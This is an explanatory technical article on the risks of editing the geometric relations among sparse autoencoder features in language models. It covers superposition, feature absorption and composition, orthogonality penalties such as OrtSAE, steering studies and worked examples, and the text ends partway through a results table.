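# Risks and side effects of editing the relations among sparse autoencoder features

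## What sparse autoencoder features are and what it means to edit their relations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each pattern of activity as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a direction that is fixed after training and a strength that varies from word to word. Many features match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits).

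Most experiments with these features change their strengths. An experimenter turns up or switches off the feature for some topic and records what the model writes. Fewer experiments change the features' directions, for example to separate two features that pointed nearly the same way or to rearrange a group of related concepts. Changing one feature's direction changes its angle to thousands of others at once, and the side effects are less well understood than those of changing its strength.

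### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output to the stream. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

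No single coordinate of the residual stream has a special role, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, and commonly assume that the stream at any moment is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present.

A space of 500 dimensions has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model probably represents many more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress features into fewer dimensions, for instance 20 features into 5, and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored extra ones along directions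 that were no longer perpendicular, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that activity along one direction changes the reading along others that aren't perpendicular to it. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 (the cosine of the angle between them, 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones), activity of strength 10 along one adds 1 to the reading along the other. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can remove small errors, so the networks did better with superposition than without it.

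### How a sparse autoencoder works

The SAE is an attempt to undo superposition by finding the original directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to language models in much the same form. With small differences in the offsets, it has two steps:

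f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Here x is the model's activation vector at one token. The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn it into f, a long list of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder matrix D and the offset c turn the list back into x̂, the reconstruction. Written out, the second line is x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the i-th column of D. That column is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

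L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the feature strengths, which drives most of them to zero. TopK SAEs, a later design, drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths at each token. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer with 512 neurons.

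The encoder determines when a feature fires, and the decoder determines what it adds. Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both jobs, but most later SAEs learn two, which can differ considerably. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that the mean cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was about 0.8 in the later layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B, about 0.55 in some early layers, and clearly lower throughout Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers who study relations among features mostly measure them using the decoder. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that decoder weights carry the content a feature writes into the residual stream, while encoder weights act as gates and are a poor measure of whether two features duplicate each other.

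A drawback of this choice is that a decoder direction can be exactly right while the matching encoder entry is almost never selected to fire, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out. A dictionary with well-placed directions may therefore still contain features that do nothing. Likewise, moving only the decoder directions of a finished SAE does not change its firing pattern.

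### Relational geometry

Relational geometry is the pattern of angles and distances among features, or among a model's representations of concepts. Features and concept representations are different objects, and editing the geometry of one does not necessarily change the geometry of the other.

For an SAE the object is a table of cosine similarities between decoder directions, with one row and one column per feature:

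Cᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

When all directions have length 1, this table is the matrix product DᵀD. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, summarize it by the mean self-coherence, which is the average squared cosine over all pairs of distinct features. This average cannot be zero when the features outnumber the dimensions, and a result in geometry called the Welch bound gives a lower bound on it. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the bound corresponds to a root-mean-square cosine of only about 0.02. Having more features than dimensions therefore does not by itself force any pair to have a cosine of 0.5, so a cosine that large needs another explanation, in the model or in the way the SAE was trained.

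The relations among concepts in the model itself can be described by a table of distances. To build it, a researcher picks some concepts, such as the twelve months, runs texts about each through the model, and averages the activation vectors into one representation r(a) for each concept a. The table lists ‖r(a) − r(b)‖ for every pair and doesn't require an SAE. If the months lie on a ring, December is next to January. Researchers call such a ring a manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space along which related concepts lie.

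Let g be the difference between the feature strengths for concept a and those for concept b. The squared distance between the two reconstructions is then gᵀDᵀD g, which depends on the angles in the dictionary, which features are active, and how strongly. Changing the strengths can move two concepts apart without changing any angle, and a dictionary with quite different angles can give the same distances if the strengths also change. Evidence about editing distances in a model therefore applies only partly to editing SAE angles.

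Angles also depend on the model's coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying an invertible linear map to a model's word embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, gives an identical model. Such a map can change the angles if it stretches the space rather than only rotating it. Changed angles therefore don't prove that the model's behaviour has changed. They matter when the layers that read the residual stream have not changed to match.

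### Clusters in real dictionaries

Interest in these patterns began when Bricken and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of their features and saw that related ones clustered together, with small angles between their directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in Gemma-2-2b, using an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features fired within the same 256-token blocks. They used only this data, not the features' directions, to sort the features into groups they called lobes. One lobe was most active on code and mathematics, another on short messages and dialogue, and a third on scientific papers.

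They then tested whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. A second grouping, based only on cosine similarities, agreed with the first by 954 standard deviations more than expected by chance. A simple classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction beat the random baseline by 74 standard deviations. With so many features, even a modest tendency would produce numbers this large, so these results rule out chance but don't show that the lobes are sharply separate.

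Li and colleagues also looked for finer structure, in the form of parallelograms like the one that man, woman, king and queen are supposed to form, but at first found mostly noise in the SAE features. In the model's own activations, they traced part of the problem to irrelevant directions, such as one for word length, and projecting these out made the parallelograms much cleaner. At the largest scale, they found that the cloud of features stretches much further along some axes than others. This unevenness is considerably stronger among SAE features than among the raw activations, so the dictionary is evidently not a plain copy of the model's geometry. The paper doesn't explain why any of the structure forms, which leaves open how much of it belongs to the model.

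### Splitting, absorption and composition

The angle between two SAE features is a measurement of the model, but three tendencies of SAEs directly affect it.

Feature splitting is the division of one broad feature into several narrower ones, usually as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64 text in a dictionary of 512 features. With 4,096 features they found three: one responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and one responded to base64 that encodes ASCII text. With 16,384 they found many more. The narrower features have similar effects on the model's predictions, so they tend to have similar directions.

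Feature absorption occurs when a broad feature fails to fire on certain cases because a narrower feature fires in its place. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires on tokens beginning with S but not on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" fires there and also represents the first letter. The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two.

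Setting a small cosine to zero can remove information that the model uses. The "short" feature has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a separately trained classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the value for the main S feature. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. After Chanin and colleagues removed the small shared component, switching the feature off no longer significantly affected the model's spelling. An edit that set the 0.12 to zero would therefore remove from the reconstruction the information that "short" starts with S, unless the main S feature began to fire on that word.

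Feature composition is the merging of independent features into one combined feature. In an example from *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025), an SAE whose inputs often include red squares learns a "red square" feature in place of separate ones for "red" and "square". This again reduces the number of active features from two to one. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, a 2024 forum post, had already argued that the sparsity penalty would push SAEs to learn features for common combinations.

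Composition and absorption both create angles that the model may not have. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, their combined direction is 45 degrees from each, a cosine of about 0.71. Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect by training an SAE with four entries on synthetic data made from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 fired only if feature 0 did, the SAE still learned feature 0 correctly, but its entry for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two, so the angle between the two entries was about 45 degrees instead of the true 90.

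*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that this holds beyond one small experiment. Dorrell takes an idealised version of the SAE loss, with no limits on the encoder, and derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. The condition relates the cosines between a feature and all the others to the data on which that feature is off. It implies that an optimal dictionary contains no feature that fires only while another is on, so it cannot contain both a general base64 feature and a feature for ASCII within base64, however the model itself stores them. It also implies that two features that are never off together cannot keep closely aligned directions, because merging them would lower the loss. If an edit produces angles that violate the condition, more training under the same loss would tend to move them back. Dorrell also found that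 real SAEs meet the condition on the dataset they were trained on and fail it increasingly on more distant ones, so the angles are specific to the training text as well as the model.

Other evidence supports this. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that features of a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two SAEs with the same training data can learn partly different features. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* provides some evidence against it, finding that in two large embedding models, SAEs of increasing size recover a growing set of stable features. Angles among stable features are a better guide to the model than angles among the rest, but a table of cosines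 alone does not show which features are stable.

### Strength edits and relational edits

The usual intervention on an SAE feature leaves all of this geometry alone. To ablate a feature is to set its strength to zero; to clamp it is to hold the strength at a chosen value. Cunningham and colleagues used a more general version, in which they copied feature strengths from one sentence into another. If the model has strength fⱼ for feature j on the original sentence and f′ⱼ on a variant with a different name in it, the edited activation is

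x′ = x + Σ (f′ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

with the sum running over the chosen features. Every term is a change in strength multiplied by an unchanged direction. The intervention moves the activation to another point in the space, and the table of cosines is the same before and after.

A relational edit is an intervention intended to change the table itself, or the table of distances between concepts. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can also shift representations relative to one another, but it isn't a relational edit if no one intended the shift.

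Researchers can make such an edit in the dictionary, in the model's weights, or in the activations during a single run. Korznikov and colleagues edit only the dictionary, by penalizing high cosines between decoder directions while they train the SAE. The language model doesn't change, so any harm is confined to the quality of the SAE's description and to later uses of it, such as feeding the reconstruction back into the model or steering with the new directions (adding them to the activations while the model runs). *MetaSAEs* (2026) also edits only the dictionary, penalizing directions that a second SAE can rebuild from a few simpler pieces.

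An edit to the weights affects every later use of the model, including uses that nobody tested. Miller and colleagues combine a weight edit with an edit to the dictionary. They train an SAE to have feature directions that are close to perpendicular, and place it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B so that all information must pass through it. They then freeze the decoder and fine-tune the model around it. In one demonstration, they replaced the feature for the name Mike with a feature for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem about writing letters. The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer, 624 pages.

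A researcher can edit the activations by shifting the vectors as they pass through a layer, which can bring two concepts closer together or change their order. The weights don't change, so the edit and any damage it causes last only as long as the run.

There is little direct evidence on relations among SAE features. It comes from dictionaries trained with a penalty on similar or decomposable directions, and from a model that Miller and colleagues fine-tuned around such a dictionary. Research on editing stored facts, on training losses that set distances between representations, and on temporary shifts in activations mostly concerns relations among the model's own representations, without an SAE. Its results apply to SAE features only to the extent that the dictionary tracks those representations. Other studies hold SAE features in place during fine-tuning, or measure them before and after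 ordinary fine-tuning. These help answer the narrower question of whether a change to features lasts once training resumes, but they don't deliberately change the angles between features.

### Measures of damage

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's total squared error to the activations' total squared distance from their mean, so a value of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. It tests the dictionary, but it is a poor test of an edit to the model's weights, because such an edit changes the activations themselves and an SAE could reconstruct a damaged model's activations very well.

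Researchers measure how an edit changes the model's behavior by comparing its next-token probabilities before and after the edit. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the original probability and q the new one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Korznikov and colleagues use it to check whether the model still predicts the same text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. When an edit is supposed to change the output, KL divergence alone cannot distinguish the intended change from the side effects, so the experimenter has to measure it on text the edit should not affect.

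Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly, such as those in GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. It is the closest of these measures to what people usually mean by lost capability, but it covers only the skills that the benchmark tests. For example, an arithmetic score doesn't show whether the model can still put the months in order.

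## What the existing angles between features do, and what an edit disturbs

The angles between features could be an accident of packing many directions into a space with fewer dimensions. If so, making related features perpendicular would remove noise and do little harm. But if the angles carry information that the model uses, the same edit would do damage. Both happen in small networks, where overlap helps some features that tend to occur together, but for many others is interference that the network has to suppress.

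The evidence is indirect. Researchers trained small networks from scratch and changed a larger model's activations for a single run, but they did not edit an angle and measure the damage in either case.

### Overlap between correlated features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on a task where they knew the true features. They took the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out prepositions and words such as "the". Each training example covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only which of the words appear there. The network has to compress this list into a few hundred dimensions and recover it. The words are correlated as in ordinary text, so "December" often appears alongside "Christmas".

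The network gives each word i a direction wᵢ and rebuilds its entry as

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, the sum runs over all the other words, and bᵢ is an offset. The sum is the interference. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, it is mostly noise that the ReLU and a negative offset filter out.

Interference can also help, for example when two words always appear together. The network can give both words the same direction, with a squared length of 1/2. When they appear, each word's output entry receives 1/2 from that word and 1/2 from the other, for the correct total of 1. Compared with separate directions, this uses half the total squared weight and one dimension instead of two. But if either word appeared alone, its output would be only 1/2.

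Prieto and colleagues derive a general version for networks without the ReLU. If the data vary in only m dimensions, the interference on each word is proportional to the word's own signal, and the total squared weight is m. A network that filters out interference needs a weight of about 1 for every word. Overlap is therefore useful when the network has few dimensions or when training penalizes large weights through weight decay, which is common in training language models.

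The trained networks followed this pattern. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, such as sports or proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they grew stronger again when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a ring. A plain linear decoder recovered them with an explained variance of 0.98, although no two months were perpendicular.

The network recovers some words mainly through their overlap with other words. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely recovers it. In real passages, which often contain the band members' surnames and other related words, the explained variance for "Beatles" is above 0.5. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained the word. By the formula above, if an edit removed every overlap with "Beatles" but left its length and offset unchanged, the network would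 recover the word in real passages no better than it does when the word appears alone.

The value of the "Christmas" feature depends on its angles with several other features. Alone, "Christmas" reaches only 0.2 instead of its target of 1, and "December" supplies part of the rest. A passage that lists all twelve months doesn't trigger a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions almost cancel. If an edit removed only the overlap with "December", "Christmas" would lose that support in December passages. In passages that list every month, the other eleven would together push "Christmas" down. Prieto and colleagues did not try this edit, but these effects follow from their formula.

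### Overlap that only costs

Many words don't benefit in this way. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU to remove interference. Both mechanisms can act on the same word. For "Beatles", the negative offset prevents a false positive when the context fits but the word is absent.

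How a network arranges correlated features depends on how many dimensions it has. In a synthetic test with 12 features correlated in a ring, networks with fewer than 6 dimensions kept the ring. With 6 to 10 dimensions, they placed features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to zero out the negative readings. With 12 dimensions, one per feature, the directions were perpendicular and the ring disappeared.

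*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives a less favourable account of overlap. In its toy model, when the network stores far more features than it has dimensions, the loss depends mainly on a weighted sum of squared overlaps. Every overlap adds to that sum, so in that model any edit that reduced overlaps and changed nothing else would lower the loss. The two results are compatible if the benefit of overlap depends on correlations in the data. A cosine alone therefore doesn't show whether an overlap is useful. An editor also needs to know how often the two features occur together and whether later layers use the shared part.

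### Geometry that the model computes with

Useful geometry can also arise without correlation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the compass direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because a map lets it compute the direction by subtracting coordinates.

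Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22.4% when they removed those directions and kept the rest. The distances between cities are part of the calculation, and moving one city would change its relation to all the others.

A ring of months in a language model could come from correlations, from the model calculating with positions on the ring, or from both. In the first case, an edit mainly risks making words harder to recover from their context, and in the second it risks wrong answers. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence, but leave the harder cases in real models to future work.

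Words can cluster neatly by meaning even when the network represents them poorly. Words that were recovered poorly, with an explained variance below 0.3, were still grouped near words of related meaning. The network had placed them along directions shared with those related words but stored little about each one.

These results concern a network's own features, so they apply to an SAE only to the extent that its decoder directions match those features. The autoencoders studied are also much simpler than a language model. However, the same researchers found similar clusters and a ring of months in a two-layer transformer they trained to record which words had appeared so far.

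### A two-feature example

The harm from editing only the dictionary is easy to calculate in two dimensions. Suppose two features have decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and have a cosine similarity of 0.6. An editor makes them perpendicular by replacing d₂ with (0, 1), without changing the language model.

Suppose both features are active with strength 1, so the model's activation is d₁ + d₂ = (1.6, 0.8). With the old strengths, the edited dictionary rebuilds it as (1, 1). The difference is (0.6, −0.2), which gives a squared error of 0.40, or 12.5% of the activation's squared length of 3.2. Editing only the decoder causes this error, because the encoder still produces the old strengths. Retraining the encoder can fix it, since strengths of 1.6 and 0.8 rebuild the activation exactly.

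Now suppose only the second feature is active, so that the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The old dictionary could describe it with one feature, but the new one needs two, with strengths 0.6 and 0.8. If the SAE may use only one, the best choice is the new second feature at strength 0.8, which leaves a squared error of 0.36 out of 1. Any encoder must therefore accept either an extra active feature or a larger error. In a TopK SAE, the extra feature takes a slot that another feature could have used. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths rises from 1 to 1.4.

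The first feature also changes its meaning, because with the new strengths it is active for the second concept as well as its own. If the concepts were December and Christmas, the December feature would now fire on a text about Christmas shopping that never mentions the month.

If the old dictionary was exact and an edit turns one feature of strength s through an angle θ, keeping the old strengths gives a squared error of 2s²(1 − cos θ). In the example, s is 1 and cos θ is 0.8, so the error is 0.40. A turn of 10 degrees would give about 0.03. The error arises because the feature's new direction no longer matches the data. It does not depend on the other feature, so it is the same whether or not the two ever fire together.

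Editing the model itself could disrupt later layers instead. If the model's weights were changed so that it wrote the second concept along (0, 1), a new SAE could describe the activations perfectly with two perpendicular features. But a later layer that reads the first coordinate would receive 1 instead of 1.6 when both concepts are present, and 0 instead of 0.6 when only the second is. If that layer relied on the 0.6, it would need retraining too.

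### How close to perpendicular a dictionary can be

The Welch bound limits how far an editor can go in making a whole dictionary perpendicular. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d larger than m,

mean squared cosine ≥ (d − m) / (m(d − 1))

where the mean runs over all pairs of different features.

The proof uses the table of cosines. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal d/m. The squared entries therefore add up to at least d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal and dividing by the d(d − 1) remaining entries gives the bound. For example, three directions in a plane have a mean squared cosine of at least 1/4, which they reach when they are 120 degrees apart.

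For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the bound is about 0.00042. Its square root is the minimum root-mean-square cosine of 0.02 mentioned earlier, which corresponds to an angle of nearly 89 degrees, so the directions can be nearly orthogonal but not perfectly so. The size of the dictionary hardly matters at this scale. The minimum is 0.019 with 16,384 directions and stays below 0.021 however many an SAE adds.

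Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues write in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that a dictionary reaches the bound only if its directions spread evenly over all the axes of the space. Li and colleagues measured an uneven spread, so a real dictionary is above this minimum.

The bound concerns average overlap. As *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out, it doesn't determine which pair overlaps, or how harmful the overlap is for a particular task. A second inequality in Suvorikova and colleagues limits how many close pairs a dictionary can contain for a given average. Even at the minimum average overlap for 65,536 features, it would allow each feature an average of up to about 110 others with an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more. A low average overlap is therefore weak evidence that an edit has separated the features that were crowded together.

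### Crowded features and steering strength

In a real model, steering with a feature that has close neighbours also pushes activations along the neighbours' directions. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether this makes crowded features easier to steer. They changed activations during single runs without changing the models or dictionaries.

They chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that measurably affected the model's output. They added each feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at strengths from 0.25 to 20 while the model answered 100 prompts, and recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a feature and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

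In Gemma-2-9B, more crowded features tended to need smaller strengths. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546 at layer 20, where −1 would mean that a more crowded feature always needed less. In Gemma-2-2B the correlation was −0.288 at layer 20 and −0.512 at layer 22, but it disappeared at layer 24. In Llama-3.1-8B the strongest correlation was −0.266, with crowding measured by the cosine with the single nearest neighbour.

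In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, crowding didn't predict the order at all among the 98 features that reached the threshold. Features that never reached it tended to be more crowded, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma. The researchers suggest that the way this SAE was trained made its features more evenly spaced.

Even in Gemma, the measure predicts only the order of the strengths. A regression on crowding and related measures explained almost none of the variation in their values. The keyword test that identified refusals also missed about 42% of them. Khan and colleagues argue that the true relationship is therefore probably stronger than the one they report.

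The researchers attribute the pattern to what the neighbouring features represent. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easy features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard ones, so steering with an easy feature also pushed toward refusal through its neighbours. The support for this explanation is moderate, because the researchers built the refusal direction from the selected features. A feature that lies close to others in that set will tend to score well on both measures.

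The study also shows that real dictionaries are far from the Welch bound. For the selected features in a 65,536-entry dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the cosine with the nearest neighbour averaged 0.547, about 27 times the minimum root-mean-square value. In a dictionary a quarter of the size, it averaged 0.392. The bound is almost the same for both dictionaries, so lack of space can't explain the difference, and feature splitting is a likelier cause.

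If the neighbours contribute to the effect, moving them would make earlier steering strengths unreliable. This is an inference, since nobody has moved a feature's neighbours and measured the required strength again. It applies most clearly to edits of the model's weights. If such an edit spread refusal-related directions apart, a strength that used to add 10 points to the refusal rate would probably add fewer. If the edit drew them together, the same strength could add more than intended.

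If an edit changes only the dictionary, adding the same vector to the model still has the same effect, wherever the other dictionary entries point. The old steering strength would fail only if the model was running on the SAE's reconstructions, or if the steered direction had moved too, as it probably would if someone retrained the whole SAE. Anyone who edits relations should therefore measure steering strengths again afterwards, at least for features near the ones that moved.

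### Side effects on other features

Khan and colleagues did not test whether steering with crowded features also disturbs unrelated behaviour. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) examined side effects using 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token of a passage, then measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the output changed in the same direction across passages. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that changed by more than a small threshold.

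Duan then tried to predict both from facts available before any steering. These included crowding, how often the feature fires, and its "logit footprint", the size of its direct effect on the model's raw scores for the next token. In a final test, Duan used the predictions to select clean and messy features from a group not used to fit them, then compared the two on new passages, dividing collateral by the size of the effect on the output.

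| Model | Average crowding | Strongest single predictor | Where the predicted-clean features did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.390 | Crowding, for collateral (0.466) | Stability and collateral |
| Pythia-70M | 0.369 | Logit footprint, for collateral (0.391) | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | Length of the encoder vector, for stability (0.350) | Collateral, slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.258 | Logit footprint, for collateral (0.464) | Collateral |

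In GPT-2-small, crowded features disturbed more downstream features. Features that looked clean from their geometry alone caused about 13% less collateral disturbance for the same size of effect. The evidence for this difference was weaker than the evidence for stability. The difference was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and it weakened when Duan doubled the steering strength.

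Together with the results on refusal, this suggests a trade-off in which close neighbours can reduce the strength needed to steer a feature but also spread its effects. An edit that separated these features might reduce the spread but require stronger steering. However, the two findings come from different models. Khan and colleagues saw their clearest pattern in Gemma, where Duan found the weakest overall signal, and geometry alone barely predicted side effects in Pythia. Duan concludes that the general method of predicting side effects transfers between models better than any single predictor does. No result so far supports the claim that less crowding means fewer side effects in every model.

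### From decoder angles to effects on the output

The angle between two features' decoder directions is also a poor guide to how the features' effects on the output are related. The immediate change from removing a feature always lies along its decoder direction, but later layers process that change differently depending on the rest of the text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts and compared the changes in the model's next-token scores. They tested three SAEs at layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. Among features that helped the model recall which country a city is in and were active in enough contexts to analyse, only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 changed the scores in one consistent direction.

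When a feature's effects had a recognizable structure, they usually covered several directions. This was true of 14% to 36% of the features, depending on the SAE. Most of the others had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for. Features that supported copying and rule-following were even less regular, and only 3 of 239 had a single consistent direction. This is understandable, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different words.

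All of this comes from one layer of one fairly small model. It still limits what an editor can expect from a relational edit, because setting the cosine between two decoder directions does not determine how their effects relate.

Suvorikova and colleagues show mathematically how far the similarity of two features' directions can differ from the similarity of their effects. If each feature's contribution is small and later layers respond to it roughly linearly, the similarity of the effects equals a measure of how much the features fire together, multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the later layers have transformed them.

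Let u be a direction that has no effect on the later layers' output, and v a perpendicular direction that does. Two features that point along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a cosine of about 0.98, but their effects on the output are exactly opposite. An editor who mistook them for duplicates and merged them into u would remove both effects. Two perpendicular features can also have the same effect, so an edit that made all decoder directions perpendicular could leave the effects of such a pair just as entangled as before.

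These are constructed cases, and the paper doesn't estimate how common they are in real dictionaries. Miller and colleagues prove a theorem linking interference between features to errors in the model's output, but an editor can't tell from a cosine table alone which angles matter to later layers. The editor can test a pair more directly by steering with each feature before and after the edit and comparing the changes in the output across many texts.

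## Training a dictionary whose features are pushed apart

In September 2025, Korznikov and colleagues introduced OrtSAE (orthogonal sparse autoencoder), which adds a penalty on similar feature directions. The penalty changes only the dictionary. Absorption fell by more than half, and reconstruction barely worsened. It is less clear whether the new directions match the model's concepts better or only reduce the penalty.

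### The penalty and the training setup

A dictionary of 65,536 features contains about 2.1 billion pairs, too many to compare at every training step. Korznikov and colleagues therefore shuffle the features at each step into 8 random chunks of 8,192. For each feature they find the largest cosine with any other feature in its chunk, square it, and average the result over all m features:

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

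Here j runs over the other features in the same chunk as i. The SAE then minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.25 P + A

where A is a small standard term that revives features that have stopped firing.

Two close features land in the same chunk about once in eight steps, so over a long training run every close pair shares a chunk at some point. With smaller chunks, this happens less often. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour rose from about 0.10 with 4 chunks to 0.20 with 64.

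The penalty depends only on the largest cosine, so it does not affect two features that point in opposite directions. Miller and colleagues instead penalize the squared overlap of every pair, which acts less directly on crowded features.

OrtSAE builds on BatchTopK, which Leask and colleagues introduced. BatchTopK keeps the largest feature strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active features varies from token to token around a fixed average. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens of web text. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 25 to 130 active features per token. They repeated the comparison at layer 20 of both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with an average of 70. A version that computes the penalty only every fifth step took 4% to 11% longer to train than BatchTopK, depending on the number of chunks.

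### How the penalty acts on absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and what is specific to the word "short" along (0, 1). Since "short" always starts with S, its activation is (1, 1). An SAE with absorption has a parent feature along (1, 0) and a child feature along (1, 1)/√2. On "short", only the child fires, with a strength of 1.41, and it reconstructs the activation exactly. The parent and child directions have a cosine of 0.71.

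The penalty pushes the child toward (0, 1). If the child then fired alone, it would leave a squared error of 1 out of 2, so the encoder has to fire the parent on "short" again. As in the earlier two-feature example, this requires a second active feature when only a limited number can be active at once.

The penalty doesn't determine which of the two features moves. Turning the parent to (0.71, −0.71) and leaving the child in place would also make them perpendicular. "Short" would then need one feature, and every other word with S would need two. A tight budget favours the arrangement with fewer active features overall, so the parent keeps its direction only if it occurs more often without the child than with it. This holds for a letter and a single word, but if a parent almost always occurs with the same child, the penalty could preserve the wrong direction.

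Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, object that this approach is indirect, because absorption concerns when features fire, while the penalty acts on their directions. Their method penalizes pairs of features that point in similar directions, in proportion to how strongly the two fire across a batch.

### Results on Gemma and Llama

Korznikov and colleagues also compared OrtSAE with the Matryoshka SAE, in which the first features of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the rest. The table gives their results at layer 20. The absorption rate is measured on first-letter features, such as the one for S. Composition is the explained variance of a second SAE that reconstructs the decoder directions from a few simpler pieces, so a lower score means the features are harder to break down.

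| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.490 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.349 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.340 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 | 0.461 |
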